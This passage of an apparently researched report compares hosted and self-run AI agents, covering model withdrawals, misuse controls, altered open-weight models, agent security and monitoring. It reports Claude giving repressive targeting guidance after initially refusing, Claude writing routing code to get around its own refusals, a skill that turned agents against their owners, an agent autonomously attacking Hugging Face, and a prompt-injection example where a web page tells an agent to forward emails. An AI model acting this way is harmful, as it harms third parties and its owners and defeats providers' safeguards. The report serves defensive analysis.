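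The change also made hosted agents more attractive. Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* shows that subscriptions still cover the company's own agent products, including Claude Code and Cowork. A person who wants Claude to run errands all day can now pay a fixed price to use an agent on Anthropic's terms, or a variable and possibly much higher price to run one on their own terms. Providers can use pricing like this to discourage self-hosting without withdrawing anything.

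### The court order to keep ChatGPT logs

In May 2025 a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company over copyright and wanted the logs as evidence. The order applied to free and ordinary paid accounts, and covered even chats that users had deleted. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or developers whose contracts said OpenAI would store nothing. The duty to keep new conversations ended in late September.

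In Zou's choice experiment, respondents had to assume that companies would keep their privacy promises. Here, a court overrode such a promise in a case to which the users weren't parties. People running local models weren't exposed to this, but neither were businesses that had paid for stricter terms, even though they still used OpenAI's machines.

ChatGPT kept growing despite the order. OpenAI reported about 500 million weekly users at the end of March 2025 and 700 million in early August. A million people could have left because of the order without a noticeable effect on an increase of 200 million. Many users probably never heard about it, and those who did couldn't retrieve what OpenAI had already stored.

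### Why few people needed their own model

In each case, people could continue with a hosted service, often from the same company.

| Event | Warning | What users lost | Easiest replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, February 2023 | None | A feature and, for many, the companion's personality | Another companion app |
| ChatGPT logs, May 2025 | None | The ability to have chats deleted | A business plan outside the order |
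| GPT-4o, August 2025 | None | A familiar model | GPT-5, then GPT-4o again within days |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | About two weeks | The same model, permanently | Newer GPT models |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | A few hours | Anthropic's best public model for 19 days | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Character.AI, October–December 2026 | Several weeks | A say in who holds their chats | None needed, as the service continued |

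A second hosted model is usually enough protection against losing the first, as the Fable case shows. Suppose Fable is worth $20 a day more to a programmer than Opus 4.8. Losing it for 19 days costs the programmer $380. A local model would recover none of that, because Opus 4.8 remained available the whole time and the local model would presumably be weaker. A local model is useful as insurance against an outage only when no better hosted model is available.

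That could happen more easily to people outside the United States. The US government also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6, according to *Quantitative Analysis*, so a foreign user could lose several American models at once. An open-weight model would protect them, but they could rent it from a host in their own country instead of running it themselves, unless they feared their government might shut the host down.

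These cases underestimate demand in one respect, because users who lost GPT-4o or Fable couldn't get the same model back by hosting it themselves. They had to choose between hosted and local substitutes, and the hosted ones were easier to use and often better. A fairer test would be a popular host dropping an open-weight model that people were attached to. Users could then download the same weights and keep using the model, and researchers could count how many did.

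Public reactions are a poor guide to how many people would switch to a model they run themselves. Users who accept a change don't post about it, and neither do those who install a local model, so the loudest users are those who are unhappy but still hope the provider will reverse its decision. Anthropic and OpenAI have each done this at least once, which gave users a good reason to complain first and put off buying a computer to run their own model.

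## Which misuse controls survive when users run the model

A company that can cut off its customers' access to a model overnight can do the same to a criminal. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that whether people can use AI for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place. Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, so he has an interest in this view. But most safeguards do run on the provider's computers, so they don't apply when someone downloads a model and runs it themselves. Someone who runs only the agent software at home still uses the provider's model, so nearly all the safeguards still apply.

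### The controls a provider has

Providers can check who their customers are and how they pay. Anthropic can demand proof of identity if an account seems to be reselling access or operating from a country the company doesn't serve. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) shows that people get around these checks with fake accounts, stolen cards and other customers' access keys. One activist attacked European political parties for a month using only stolen keys.

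Identity checks can also widen access. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes an Anthropic verification program that lets security professionals use the company's models for work that attackers also do.

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. The effects of this training are stored in the weights, so a downloaded copy refuses too, but not reliably. A user whom Anthropic linked to China's police asked Claude for a report on suppressing unrest. Claude refused, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control".

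Filters are programs separate from the model that read requests and answers and block some of them, so they may still stop a user who gets the model to help. Developers often make them narrow to avoid obstructing legitimate work. Anthropic's biology filter mostly let through two researchers who were designing new toxins. This was because the company built it to keep novices away from known weapons, and because new toxins can also become medicines.

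Investigators can look at everything an account has done, while a filter may check only a single exchange. One Russian buyer asked Claude for price requests, tender documents and lists of suppliers. Each request looked ordinary, but together they showed an attempt to evade European export controls. This review depends on stored conversations, so it conflicts with the privacy many users want.

Once investigators find misuse, the provider can ban the account. It can also withdraw the model from everyone or limit who gets it, as Anthropic did by giving Mythos only to selected partners.

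### What moving the agent home changes

| Control | Fully hosted assistant | Self-run agent, hosted model | Self-run agent, rented open-weight model | Fully local agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment checks | Yes | Yes | If the host makes them | No |
| Trained refusals | Yes | Yes | Yes, but removable | Yes, but removable |
| Filters | Yes | Yes | If the host adds them | If the user adds them |
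| Review of the whole account | Yes | Yes, for what the model receives | If the host keeps records | No |
| Bans | Yes | Yes | From one host at a time | No |
| Staged release and withdrawal | Yes | Yes | Only before the weights are public | Only before the weights are public |

When people run the agent software at home but use a hosted model, the provider's controls still apply. The provider filters every prompt and records it under an account that it can close. By the earlier rough estimate, far more people have this arrangement than run everything locally.

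Providers have caught people who ran their own agents. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 80% had misused Claude Code, agent software that usually runs on the user's own computer. The banned users of Claude Code were no more dangerous, on average, than those who used the chat service or connected their own software.

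Anthropic also describes a Chinese-speaking group, including two computing students, that built its own system of agents around Claude and targeted about fifty organizations. The agents worked in parallel, saved target lists and stolen passwords between sessions, and kept searching for software vulnerabilities while their owners were away. The group controlled its agents' instructions and memory much as OpenClaw users do, but Anthropic could still detect the activity and ban the group's accounts.

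Self-hosting removes controls that a provider builds into its own agent, such as a required approval before the agent sends an email. It also makes switching models easier. If one model refuses a request, the software can send it to another, and a user banned by one provider can connect the agent to a different provider's model. In practice, users who switch this way face only the restrictions of the most permissive model that can do the job.

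When users rent an open-weight model, the controls depend on the host. In November 2025, Google's threat-intelligence group described malware that Russian military hackers had used against Ukraine. The malware got its commands from an open-weight Qwen model through Hugging Face's hosted service, so Hugging Face could cut it off, which it couldn't have done if the hackers had run Qwen on their own server. A host that rents out bare machines may not see the prompts.

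Customers may also be wrong about which model they are renting. Anthropic found that Moonshot had secretly passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days, while the customers thought they were using Kimi. Their prompts went to Anthropic and were subject to its controls.

On a fully local machine, only the trained refusals remain, and people can remove safeguards from released weights.

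### What providers have caught

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that since February 2024 it had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules, including influence campaigns, scams and hacking groups. Google's November 2025 report also described experimental malware that prompted Gemini to rewrite the malware's code to avoid detection. Google disabled the accounts involved.

Anthropic reports that in two weeks of April 2026, a Chinese company used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating-app personas that chatted with at least 25,000 users. Each conversation looked like ordinary roleplay, so Anthropic had to connect many accounts to see the fraud.

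A biology case shows how several controls work together and how they fail. In May 2026, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity. Such research might help with vaccines, but it could also produce a more dangerous virus. The applicants seemed to be civilian researchers, but they planned to do the work at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated further.

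The investigators found a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform hid where its traffic came from and used a service under which Anthropic stored no conversations. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to shut down the relays, and told governments and other AI companies what it had found.

The operator returned within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform with ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. The platform now sent biology questions to more permissive models, and the developer wrote a test that failed if a question Claude would refuse reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the developer had described the task as fixing excessive refusals. Claude also helped edit papers from the virus research, and those papers described the changes to the virus as a loss of function.

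The filter worked here, blocking every exchange about the original application. Anthropic learned of the platform only through the investigation. The bans were the weakest control. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists meant harm, and it withheld their names and countries, so outsiders can't check its judgment of the danger.

These reports cover only misuse that providers detected. Anthropic picked its most notable cases, and Guru and colleagues picked accounts with enough detail to classify. The share of those accounts that posed at least a medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase. Apart from one case of copying, Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos by the people in its report. The stronger safeguards may have worked, or some misuse may have escaped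 notice.

These reports describe almost no misuse of local models. Anthropic caught one Chinese defense researcher building software to plan attacks on air defenses, with a set of targets in Taiwan. The researcher also ran a model on an internal network. Anthropic knew about that model only because the researcher was using Claude on the same project.

### Counts of altered models

Counting the altered models that people share doesn't show how many people misuse them. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 models on Hugging Face, published between January 2024 and early March 2026, whose makers had deliberately removed safeguards. It also found 8,164 compressed copies, which are easier to run at home. About 89 new models appeared each month until November 2025, and about 338 a month after that.

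In an earlier count, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 11,598 altered models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. Like other download counts, this total is a poor measure of the number of users, and a few popular models could account for most of it. Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of the altered models as breaking its content rules.

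The two counts differ partly because they use different methods and different definitions of an altered model. 10a Labs used an AI model to do the sorting, and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgments. Both counts cover only published models, so they miss any that criminals keep to themselves.

Most altered models have nothing to do with crime. Developers routinely retrain open-weight models for ordinary work, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* attributes 21% of Hugging Face downloads to models retrained on examples of a task. Even people who want fewer refusals may only want to write horror stories, as some members of r/LocalLLaMA did.

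10a Labs found clearer evidence of bad intent among software projects on GitHub. It examined 1,643 projects that used or recommended an altered model and classified 25% as explicitly malicious, with purposes such as fraud or hacking. The rest could serve good or bad purposes. Few of the projects seem popular. Together they had about 11,600 stars, an average of about seven each, while OpenClaw alone had more than 360,000.

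*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable variants of image models made to depict identifiable people. People had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since late 2022, and 96% of the variants depicted women. Many were meant for making sexual images of people without their consent. Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, banned models of real people in May 2025, but it couldn't delete the copies people had already downloaded.

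Some open-weight models had weak refusals even before anyone altered them. In September 2025, the US testing center CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get past refusals. The American models in the comparison complied with 8%. The DeepSeek models it tested are now more than a year old, so newer ones may do better. A company hosting a model with equally weak refusals could at least put a filter in front of it.

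### Protections built in before release

A developer can't add filters to other people's computers, so the protection has to be in the model when it is released. One approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on data from which text about biological threats had been removed. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

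The filtered models knew much less about the subject and did just as well on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material, using up to 300 million tokens of text on biological threats. The models withstood over ten times as much of this training as models with earlier kinds of protection. But they could still use dangerous information from a prompt or a search tool. Agents usually have a search tool, so filtering protects less against misuse of an agent than of a model working from memory.

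Filtering training data also works better against some dangers than others. A developer can leave out specialized facts about pathogens without making a model worse at most jobs. Hacking ability is much harder to leave out, because a model that can find bugs for programmers to fix can also find them for attackers to exploit.

Later research has raised further doubts about filtering training data. The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, but Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) restored some of the missing ability. Anthropic reports that a model trained on a stronger model's answers can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even if few of the answers concern those subjects. It gives no figures, and it has a commercial interest in discouraging others from copying its models. But if it is right, a developer could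 filter the training data carefully and still release a dangerous model.

Developers can also test how dangerous a model could become in the wrong hands. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained a copy of the larger one to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. The copy still did worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of risk. It was slightly better at biology than existing open models, but not by enough to stop the release.

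This is more informative than testing whether the original model refuses, because it assumes somebody will remove the refusals. But it only shows what OpenAI's researchers achieved with 2025 methods. Someone might now get more out of the same weights with better agent software, and OpenAI can't take gpt-oss back if they do.

Developers also use licenses to restrict how people use their models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* finds that licenses with acceptable-use policies are replacing more permissive ones. A company that fears a lawsuit may follow these policies, but they won't stop a criminal whom nobody can identify.

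### Added harm and irreversible harm

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers should estimate an open-weight model's marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with search engines, hosted models and other tools. Someone who commits a crime with the model might have managed without it. The estimate should also allow for existing defenses. If spam filters catch phishing emails whether a person or a model wrote them, a model that writes such emails adds little harm.

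They reviewed research on several kinds of misuse and found that most of it didn't make this comparison. They judged the added risk low for finding software vulnerabilities but considerable for fake intimate images, against which defenses are poor. The count of deepfake models supports their judgment on images, but their judgment on software is out of date. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues described Claude Mythos Preview as approaching the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. An open model that could do the same would add far more risk than the open models available in 2024.

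Comparing each model only with what is already available can also hide a gradual increase in attackers' effectiveness. If ten successive releases each make attackers 5% more effective, each increase looks minor, but together they make attackers 63% more effective. A fair assessment would compare a new model with the previous one and with a world without such models.

A more serious difficulty is that a developer who gets the estimate wrong can't reverse the release. Open models have no "undo button", in the words of one paper that Lee and colleagues cite. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, makes the same point and adds that misuse of these models is harder to prevent and trace. It also acknowledges that they benefit research and people with fewer resources.

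Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of causing $100 million of harm a month. If a provider hosts it, notices the harm after a month and withdraws it, the expected harm is $5 million. If people keep using downloaded copies for two years, the expected harm is $120 million. The real difference would probably be smaller, because defenses improve and criminals move on to newer models. Withdrawing the model also takes it away from honest users.

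Copies of altered models outlast attempts to remove them. One Hugging Face account published 936 compressed versions of such models. The account has since disappeared, but 10a Labs reports that further copies still circulate.

Kapoor and Bommasani's group acknowledged that developers can't recall open models, so the two sides disagree mainly about how much this matters. It matters little for a model no better than the ones people already have, but it is a strong reason to delay releasing the first open model with a dangerous new ability.

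Some supporters of local AI accept part of this argument. Raffel, in *Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step*, wants people to move from the big providers to models of their own, but names malicious use as his greater worry about open weights. He doubts that anyone can make these models fully resistant to tampering, so he would try to make misuse require so much computing power that it isn't worth the money.

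### How long hosted controls can hold

The best open-weight models are about six or seven months behind the best closed ones, so controls on a hosted model can keep a new ability from determined criminals for roughly that long, unless the criminals get around them sooner. After that, they can download an open model with a similar ability. The delay is valuable if people use it to prepare defenses. Software companies can fix many vulnerabilities in six months, but developing a new vaccine usually takes longer.

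Filters on the strongest models also lead some users to switch to weaker ones. In May 2026, Anthropic found a researcher planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Because filters blocked this work on newer models, the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models gave mostly clerical help.

But these weaker models aren't hard to replace. Raffel points out that an open-weight Qwen model that runs on a laptop scores about as well on a general index as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is newer than Sonnet 4. The index doesn't measure skill in biology, so Qwen might have been less useful for this work. If it was good enough, the researcher could have used it without Anthropic finding out.

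On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse filters, which were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models need, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Anthropic has separately delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, attributes mainly to work on security and alignment.

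A company that had already published the weights couldn't have paused in this way. But holding a model back doesn't stop others from catching up. Suppose Anthropic delays a model by four months, and open developers match it six months after its planned release. The public would then have the filtered version for only two months before people could download a similar model.

The pause could also slow the open developers, because some of them learn from closed models. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 in which it believes Alibaba was copying Claude's abilities to improve Qwen. All the copying campaigns it detected targeted generally available models, and none targeted Mythos. If open developers rely heavily on copying, they will take longer to match a model that Anthropic keeps to itself. If they don't, the pause mostly shortens the period when people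 can get that level of ability only through a company that controls its use.

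## Security failures in agents that people run themselves

Providers' controls mostly protect other people from an AI user. People who run their own agents also have to protect themselves from strangers, which a provider's security staff would otherwise do, and many have done it badly. Running a model at home keeps prompts away from AI companies, but anyone else who gets control of an agent can do its owner a lot of harm, and preventing that takes regular upkeep.

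### Prompt injection

Suppose the dental practice's booking page contains an instruction for any AI agent that reads it to forward its owner's recent emails to a certain address. The agent opens the page to move an appointment. The agent software gives the model the owner's request and the page's text together, so the model may follow the instruction as if the owner had written it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

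In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that current language models don't enforce a security boundary between instructions and the material they process. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that he warns nobody may ever fully fix this and advises concentrating on limiting the damage.

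An attack does the most damage when the agent reads text from strangers, holds private data and can act. If an agent can read email but can't send anything or open web pages, an attacker has no easy way to get the emails out. Most useful tasks need all three, though. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) notes that agents like OpenClaw also hold passwords and access keys, and can extend themselves by installing add-ons or changing their own code.

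Hosted agents have the same weakness, but a provider can restrict what all of its agents may do. People who run their own agent have to choose the restrictions themselves. In February, the paper *Agents of Chaos* described how twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found serious failures. Steinberger complained in a post for OpenClaw that the researchers had disabled its guardrails and given the agents broad access to their machines. He added that OpenClaw is built for "one trusted person per agent". That is a fair objection to the experiment, but having one trusted owner doesn't prevent prompt injection, because anyone can email that owner.

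### Servers that strangers can reach

Some owners make an attack much easier by leaving their software open to the internet. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to everyone. *Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 report by SentinelLABS, found 175,108 open Ollama servers in 130 countries during a 293-day search with the internet-scanning company Censys.

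Most of these servers weren't open for long. Researchers saw 36% of them only once, while about 23,000 accounted for three-quarters of all sightings. Home connections often change address, so the total may count some machines more than once. A count in July 2026 found 32,723 servers, but it covered a single day and so missed servers that come and go. The lower figure therefore probably doesn't mean the problem had shrunk.

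Strangers can use an open Ollama server for free while its owner pays for the electricity. SentinelLABS worried more about the 48% of servers that reported being able to use tools. This figure may exaggerate the danger, since it shows only that the model can generate a request to use a tool. Other software has to carry out the request, as in the dentist example, and a scan of Ollama doesn't show whether that software is connected.

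An open OpenClaw gateway is potentially worse, because it connects the model to the owner's accounts. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 on January 31, 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. It found them by searching for the title of OpenClaw's control page. Most still required an access token, a kind of password, so finding the page wasn't enough to control the agent.

Later counts vary widely. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, reports more than 30,000 installations seen between January 27 and February 8. The security company SecurityScorecard found 40,214 installations at 28,663 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. For late March, *ASTELD* gives about 500,000, but CyberDesserts (2026), in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*, reports that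 Censys confirmed only 63,070 on March 31. CyberDesserts also says exposure had fallen sharply since February, but 63,070 is higher than any February count given here, so whether exposure fell depends on which counts one compares.

Estimates of how many owners were in real danger also vary. SecurityScorecard classified 63% of installations as exploitable, but SiliconANGLE (2026) puts the number open to a complete takeover at 12,812, which is 32% of the installations or 45% of the addresses. *ASTELD* puts the number that attackers could directly take over at more than 15,000, or about 3% of its much larger total. SecurityScorecard also linked the addresses of 549 installations to earlier breaches, but this doesn't show that anyone broke in through OpenClaw.

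Researchers can learn little about the owners from these scans. An internet address usually identifies a machine's network, which suggests whether the machine is in a home or a data center. That inference depends on how researchers classify the networks. SentinelLABS found 56% of Ollama servers on networks that include home internet providers, but 32% when it used broader categories, and it couldn't classify almost a fifth. At least 30% of the OpenClaw gateways Censys found were on Alibaba's cloud. Censys warns that this share partly reflects which machines its scans can detect, because many owners connect through services that hide their machines.

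### Flaws that reach hidden machines

The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* describes a flaw that let a malicious web page steal the gateway's access token through the owner's browser and then run commands on the computer. A home router doesn't stop this attack, because it goes through the browser. OpenClaw released a fix in late January, before the public disclosure on February 3, but it protected only people who installed it. The university knew of no widespread attacks.

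OpenClaw's owners have had many updates to install. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories between January 31 and April 15, about six a day. OpenClaw received 1,309 reports of flaws from January 10 to the end of April, published 535 and rejected 746 as invalid. One update can fix many flaws, so an owner who updates every week has far fewer updates to install than there are advisories. But an owner who installed OpenClaw in January and never updated it still has all the flaws found since.

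The software has since improved. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the security firm Trail of Bits confirmed 24 flaws, two of them serious and none critical, and that OpenClaw fixed everything that needed action. But some protections still require the owner to act. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026) reports that version 2.0 has a sandbox, a sealed-off area for running untrusted code, but leaves it off by default. Version 2.0 also stores passwords unencrypted.

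Tools meant to help owners can add security flaws, as happened with NemoClaw, which NVIDIA offers to make OpenClaw easier to deploy. *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Lets Malicious Websites Hijack OpenClaw AI Agents* (Waqas, 2026) reports that NemoClaw's network settings let websites reach a local Ollama server and plant instructions in the agent. Those instructions carry over into new conversations, and updating NemoClaw doesn't remove them. According to ClawBeat's *Finding Nemo(Claw)* (2026), NVIDIA had fixed the flaw on Mac and Linux but not on Windows when researchers announced it in August.

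### Malicious add-ons

Owners have also installed malware. OpenClaw users get add-ons, called skills, from the ClawHub marketplace. Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* found that about 17% of the skills it analyzed in the first week of February 2026 were malicious. More than half of these posed as cryptocurrency tools, and some stole passwords or the keys to users' coins. Others posed as updaters and maintenance tools, so even a conscientious owner could have installed one while trying to maintain the agent.

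Bitdefender classed 17% of the skills it analyzed as malicious, so a person who picked three of them at random would have had a 43% chance of getting at least one malicious skill (1 − 0.83³). The real risk was probably lower for most people. Attackers published the same skill many times under slightly different names, and Bitdefender linked 199 to a single account, so the 17% partly reflects how easy copying was. Bitdefender didn't report how many people installed each skill. The company sells security software and used the findings to promote a free tool for checking skills.

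OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, check every skill on ClawHub. VirusTotal compares each skill with known malware and has an AI model examine what the code does. ClawHub blocks skills flagged as malicious, puts a warning on suspicious ones and repeats the scan daily. OpenClaw cautioned that this was "not a silver bullet", because a skill can mislead an agent with ordinary sentences that contain no malware.

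Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five harmful skills on ClawHub between February and May. One had 22 megabytes of filler in a file, making it too large for many scanners to examine. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts that published them, and in June ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would help screen skills. Unit 42 doesn't say what share of skills was still malicious, so we can't tell how far the rate fell from 17%. Stricter screening also wrongly flags some skills. In one month, ClawHub's moderators handled about 460 appeals from the authors of such skills.

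One of the five skills made agents disloyal to their owners, a problem some people hope to avoid by running their own agents. It was presented as a way to compare banks and brokers, but its instructions had the agent recommend products through links that earned the skill's publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommended products at any time without updating the skill. The instructions were in plain text, so an owner could have found them by reading the file, but few people will read every add-on line by line.

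### Where a local prompt goes

Even if a model never sends a prompt over the internet, it can leave copies of the prompt on the computer. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) put a unique random code in each test prompt and looked for the code in places where it shouldn't have remained. They tested four open-weight models with LM Studio, Ollama and llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models.

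| Where they looked | What they found |
|---|---|
| Damaged or altered model files | llama.cpp rejected every one, in more than 12 million tests |
| Memory after a reply | 13 or 14 readable copies of the prompt; after 12 users in a row, text from 11 of them |
| Files on disk | LM Studio's default settings kept prompts in a readable log for days; no copies from Ollama |
| Other users of the same llama.cpp server | One user could open another's saved conversation in all 200 attempts |

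Partly cleaning the memory removed 69% of the leftover text, but some text from the same 11 users remained. The researchers found no copies in the memory they examined after the server program closed. In LM Studio, turning off one setting stopped the logging.

After a second user opened the first user's conversation in llama.cpp, the models repeated a secret from it in 126 of 200 attempts. Gemma and Qwen did so every time, and Phi-4 did so in one of 50 attempts. The server also replied faster when it had recently processed a prompt with the same beginning. With Qwen, the reply started after 47 milliseconds instead of 1,150, so a user could work out whether someone had already sent a particular text.

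These results are less alarming for someone who is the only user of their computer. To read the memory or the log, an attacker needs a program already running under the owner's account, and such a program could probably read OpenClaw's memory files too. The failures between users require a shared server, and a user can open someone else's conversation only if an optional feature for saving conversations is turned on. These failures matter most to a family or small office that shares one machine. For example, a brother with his own login might be able to read a teenager's questions to the household agent, even if OpenAI can't.

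Ibrahim and colleagues also monitored 205 Ollama sessions and saw no attempt to contact an outside computer. LM Studio didn't send prompts out either. People who use these programs to keep their prompts from a company therefore seem to succeed, as long as the model really runs on their machine.

### One large target or many small ones

A provider can fix a flaw in its own service for every customer at once, but it also keeps millions of people's conversations in one place. A single breach could expose all those conversations, just as one court order covered most ChatGPT users and one sale transfers Character.AI's chats.

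For an individual owner, the number of other victims matters less than their own risk. Suppose a hosted service with 10 million users has a 1% chance each year of a breach that exposes everyone, while a neglected agent at home has a 3% chance of being taken over. The hosted breach would affect far more people, but the owner of the neglected agent would be three times as likely to lose their data as a hosted user. An owner who cut the chance to 0.5% by keeping the software updated would be safer than the hosted users. The real chances are unknown, and the harm may differ, since someone who takes over an agent can use its owner's accounts as well as read old chats.

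Agents that people run at home also share security risks, because attackers can use one flaw in OpenClaw, or one popular skill, against many owners at once. SentinelLABS found that 48% of the Ollama servers ran models in the same compressed format, so a flaw in that format could affect a large share of them.

Most people who run their own agent probably use a hosted model, so their data is both at home and with the provider. Unless their contract or settings limit what the provider keeps, running the agent themselves adds the risk of keeping data at home without removing the risk of the provider keeping it.

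### What owners get without the upkeep

Controlling an agent without maintaining it can give people privacy from AI companies, but it doesn't make the agent secure. Someone who only chats with a local model that has no tools and accepts no outside connections can leave the software alone for months at fairly low risk. An agent that reads email and can spend money needs regular updates, few add-ons and narrow permissions. Automatic updates would save much of this work, but the owner would then have to trust the maintainers not to send out a bad one.

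An owner could limit the agent to one calendar, require approval before it sends anything and install updates once a week. This upkeep might fit within the 15 minutes a month suggested earlier for an agent that does most of its own maintenance. But the owner has to give the approval, because if the agent could approve its own emails, anyone who hid an instruction on the dentist's booking page could get it to approve and send one.

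## Who can monitor agents that people run themselves

When people run an agent and its model at home, AI companies can't see most of what it does. Shops still see the orders it places, and people still see the messages it sends them, but each sees only a small part of its activity. If somebody hijacks the agent and uses it to defraud strangers, the victims will want to know whose it was, but usually none of these outsiders can trace it to an owner.

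### What each party can see

Suppose an agent orders a $45 birthday cake from a bakery's website and texts 12 relatives about a surprise party. How the owner runs the agent determines what others can learn about the order and the texts.

| Who is looking | Fully hosted assistant | Self-run agent, hosted model | Self-run agent, rented open-weight model | Fully local agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company running the model | The whole task and the user's account | Prompts, answers and the account | Prompts, answers and the account | No such company |
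| Company renting out machines | The AI provider's account, not the user's | The user's account and traffic, if the agent is on a rented server | The same, and possibly the prompts | No such company |
| Authors of the agent software | The whole task, as they usually run the model too | Nothing, unless the software reports back | Nothing, unless the software reports back | Nothing, unless the software reports back |
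| Operating system maker or app store | That the app is installed | Possibly that the software is installed | Possibly that the software is installed | Possibly that the software is installed |
| Bakery and relatives | The order, or one text each | The same | The same | The same |
| Bank | Payee, amount and time | The same | The same | The same |
| The state | Whatever these companies keep, by legal demand | The same, and the owner's files if police seize the computer | The same, and the owner's files if police seize the computer | Records from the bakery, bank and phone company, and the owner's files if police seize the computer |

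When one company hosts the assistant, it can see the guest list, the order and all 12 texts. If the same account texted 4,000 strangers about an unpaid parcel fee, the company could notice the pattern and close the account. If the owner runs the agent but uses a hosted model, the model's provider still receives nearly all of this text. But the provider learns what happened only through the owner's software, so a dishonest owner could omit or misdescribe a step.

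When an agent runs entirely on its owner's computer, the bakery gets an order from a home internet connection, the bank sees a $45 payment and the phone company carries 12 texts. None of them can easily tell whether a person or an agent was responsible. The police could collect these companies' records or read the agent's logs on the computer, but they would first have to identify the owner.

Developers of open-source agent software see the least of how people use it, since anyone can remove usage reporting from their own copy. An app store can refuse to list an agent, but people can install OpenClaw without an app store.

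A model provider can learn a lot about a purchase without contacting the shop. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with a built-in agent. *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) quotes a US appeals court's description of how the agent shops on Amazon. The agent takes screenshots of the page on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on where to go next.

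Even when a provider has full records, a victim may not know which provider to ask. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes an autonomous attack on Hugging Face by an agent that OpenAI was evaluating. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed something odd in its evaluation. Hugging Face could not tell from the attack traffic that it should contact OpenAI, and the two companies understood what had happened only when their investigations connected. Both are AI companies with security teams, and a bakery that received 300 fake orders would have more trouble finding the right provider.

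### Confidential inference: privacy without ownership

A company can also host a model without being able to read its users' conversations. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) describes how this works, using a method called confidential inference.

1. The operator loads the model into an enclave, a protected area whose memory the machine's own operating system can't read.
2. The user's device and the enclave agree on a temporary secret key.
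3. The hardware signs a statement of exactly what software the enclave is running. The user's device checks the signature and compares the software with a version it trusts. This check is called remote attestation.
4. The device encrypts the prompt. The enclave decrypts it, runs the model and encrypts the answer before sending it back.

Attestation checks a fingerprint of the software. If the operator added even one line of code that saved prompts to disk, the fingerprint would change and the user's device would refuse to send anything. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* notes that an enclave also turns off debugging tools, which an engineer could otherwise use to watch the model work. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that the graphics processor needs protection as well as the main processor, because prompts pass through its memory too. Biderman and colleagues found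 that these measures slow a large model only negligibly.

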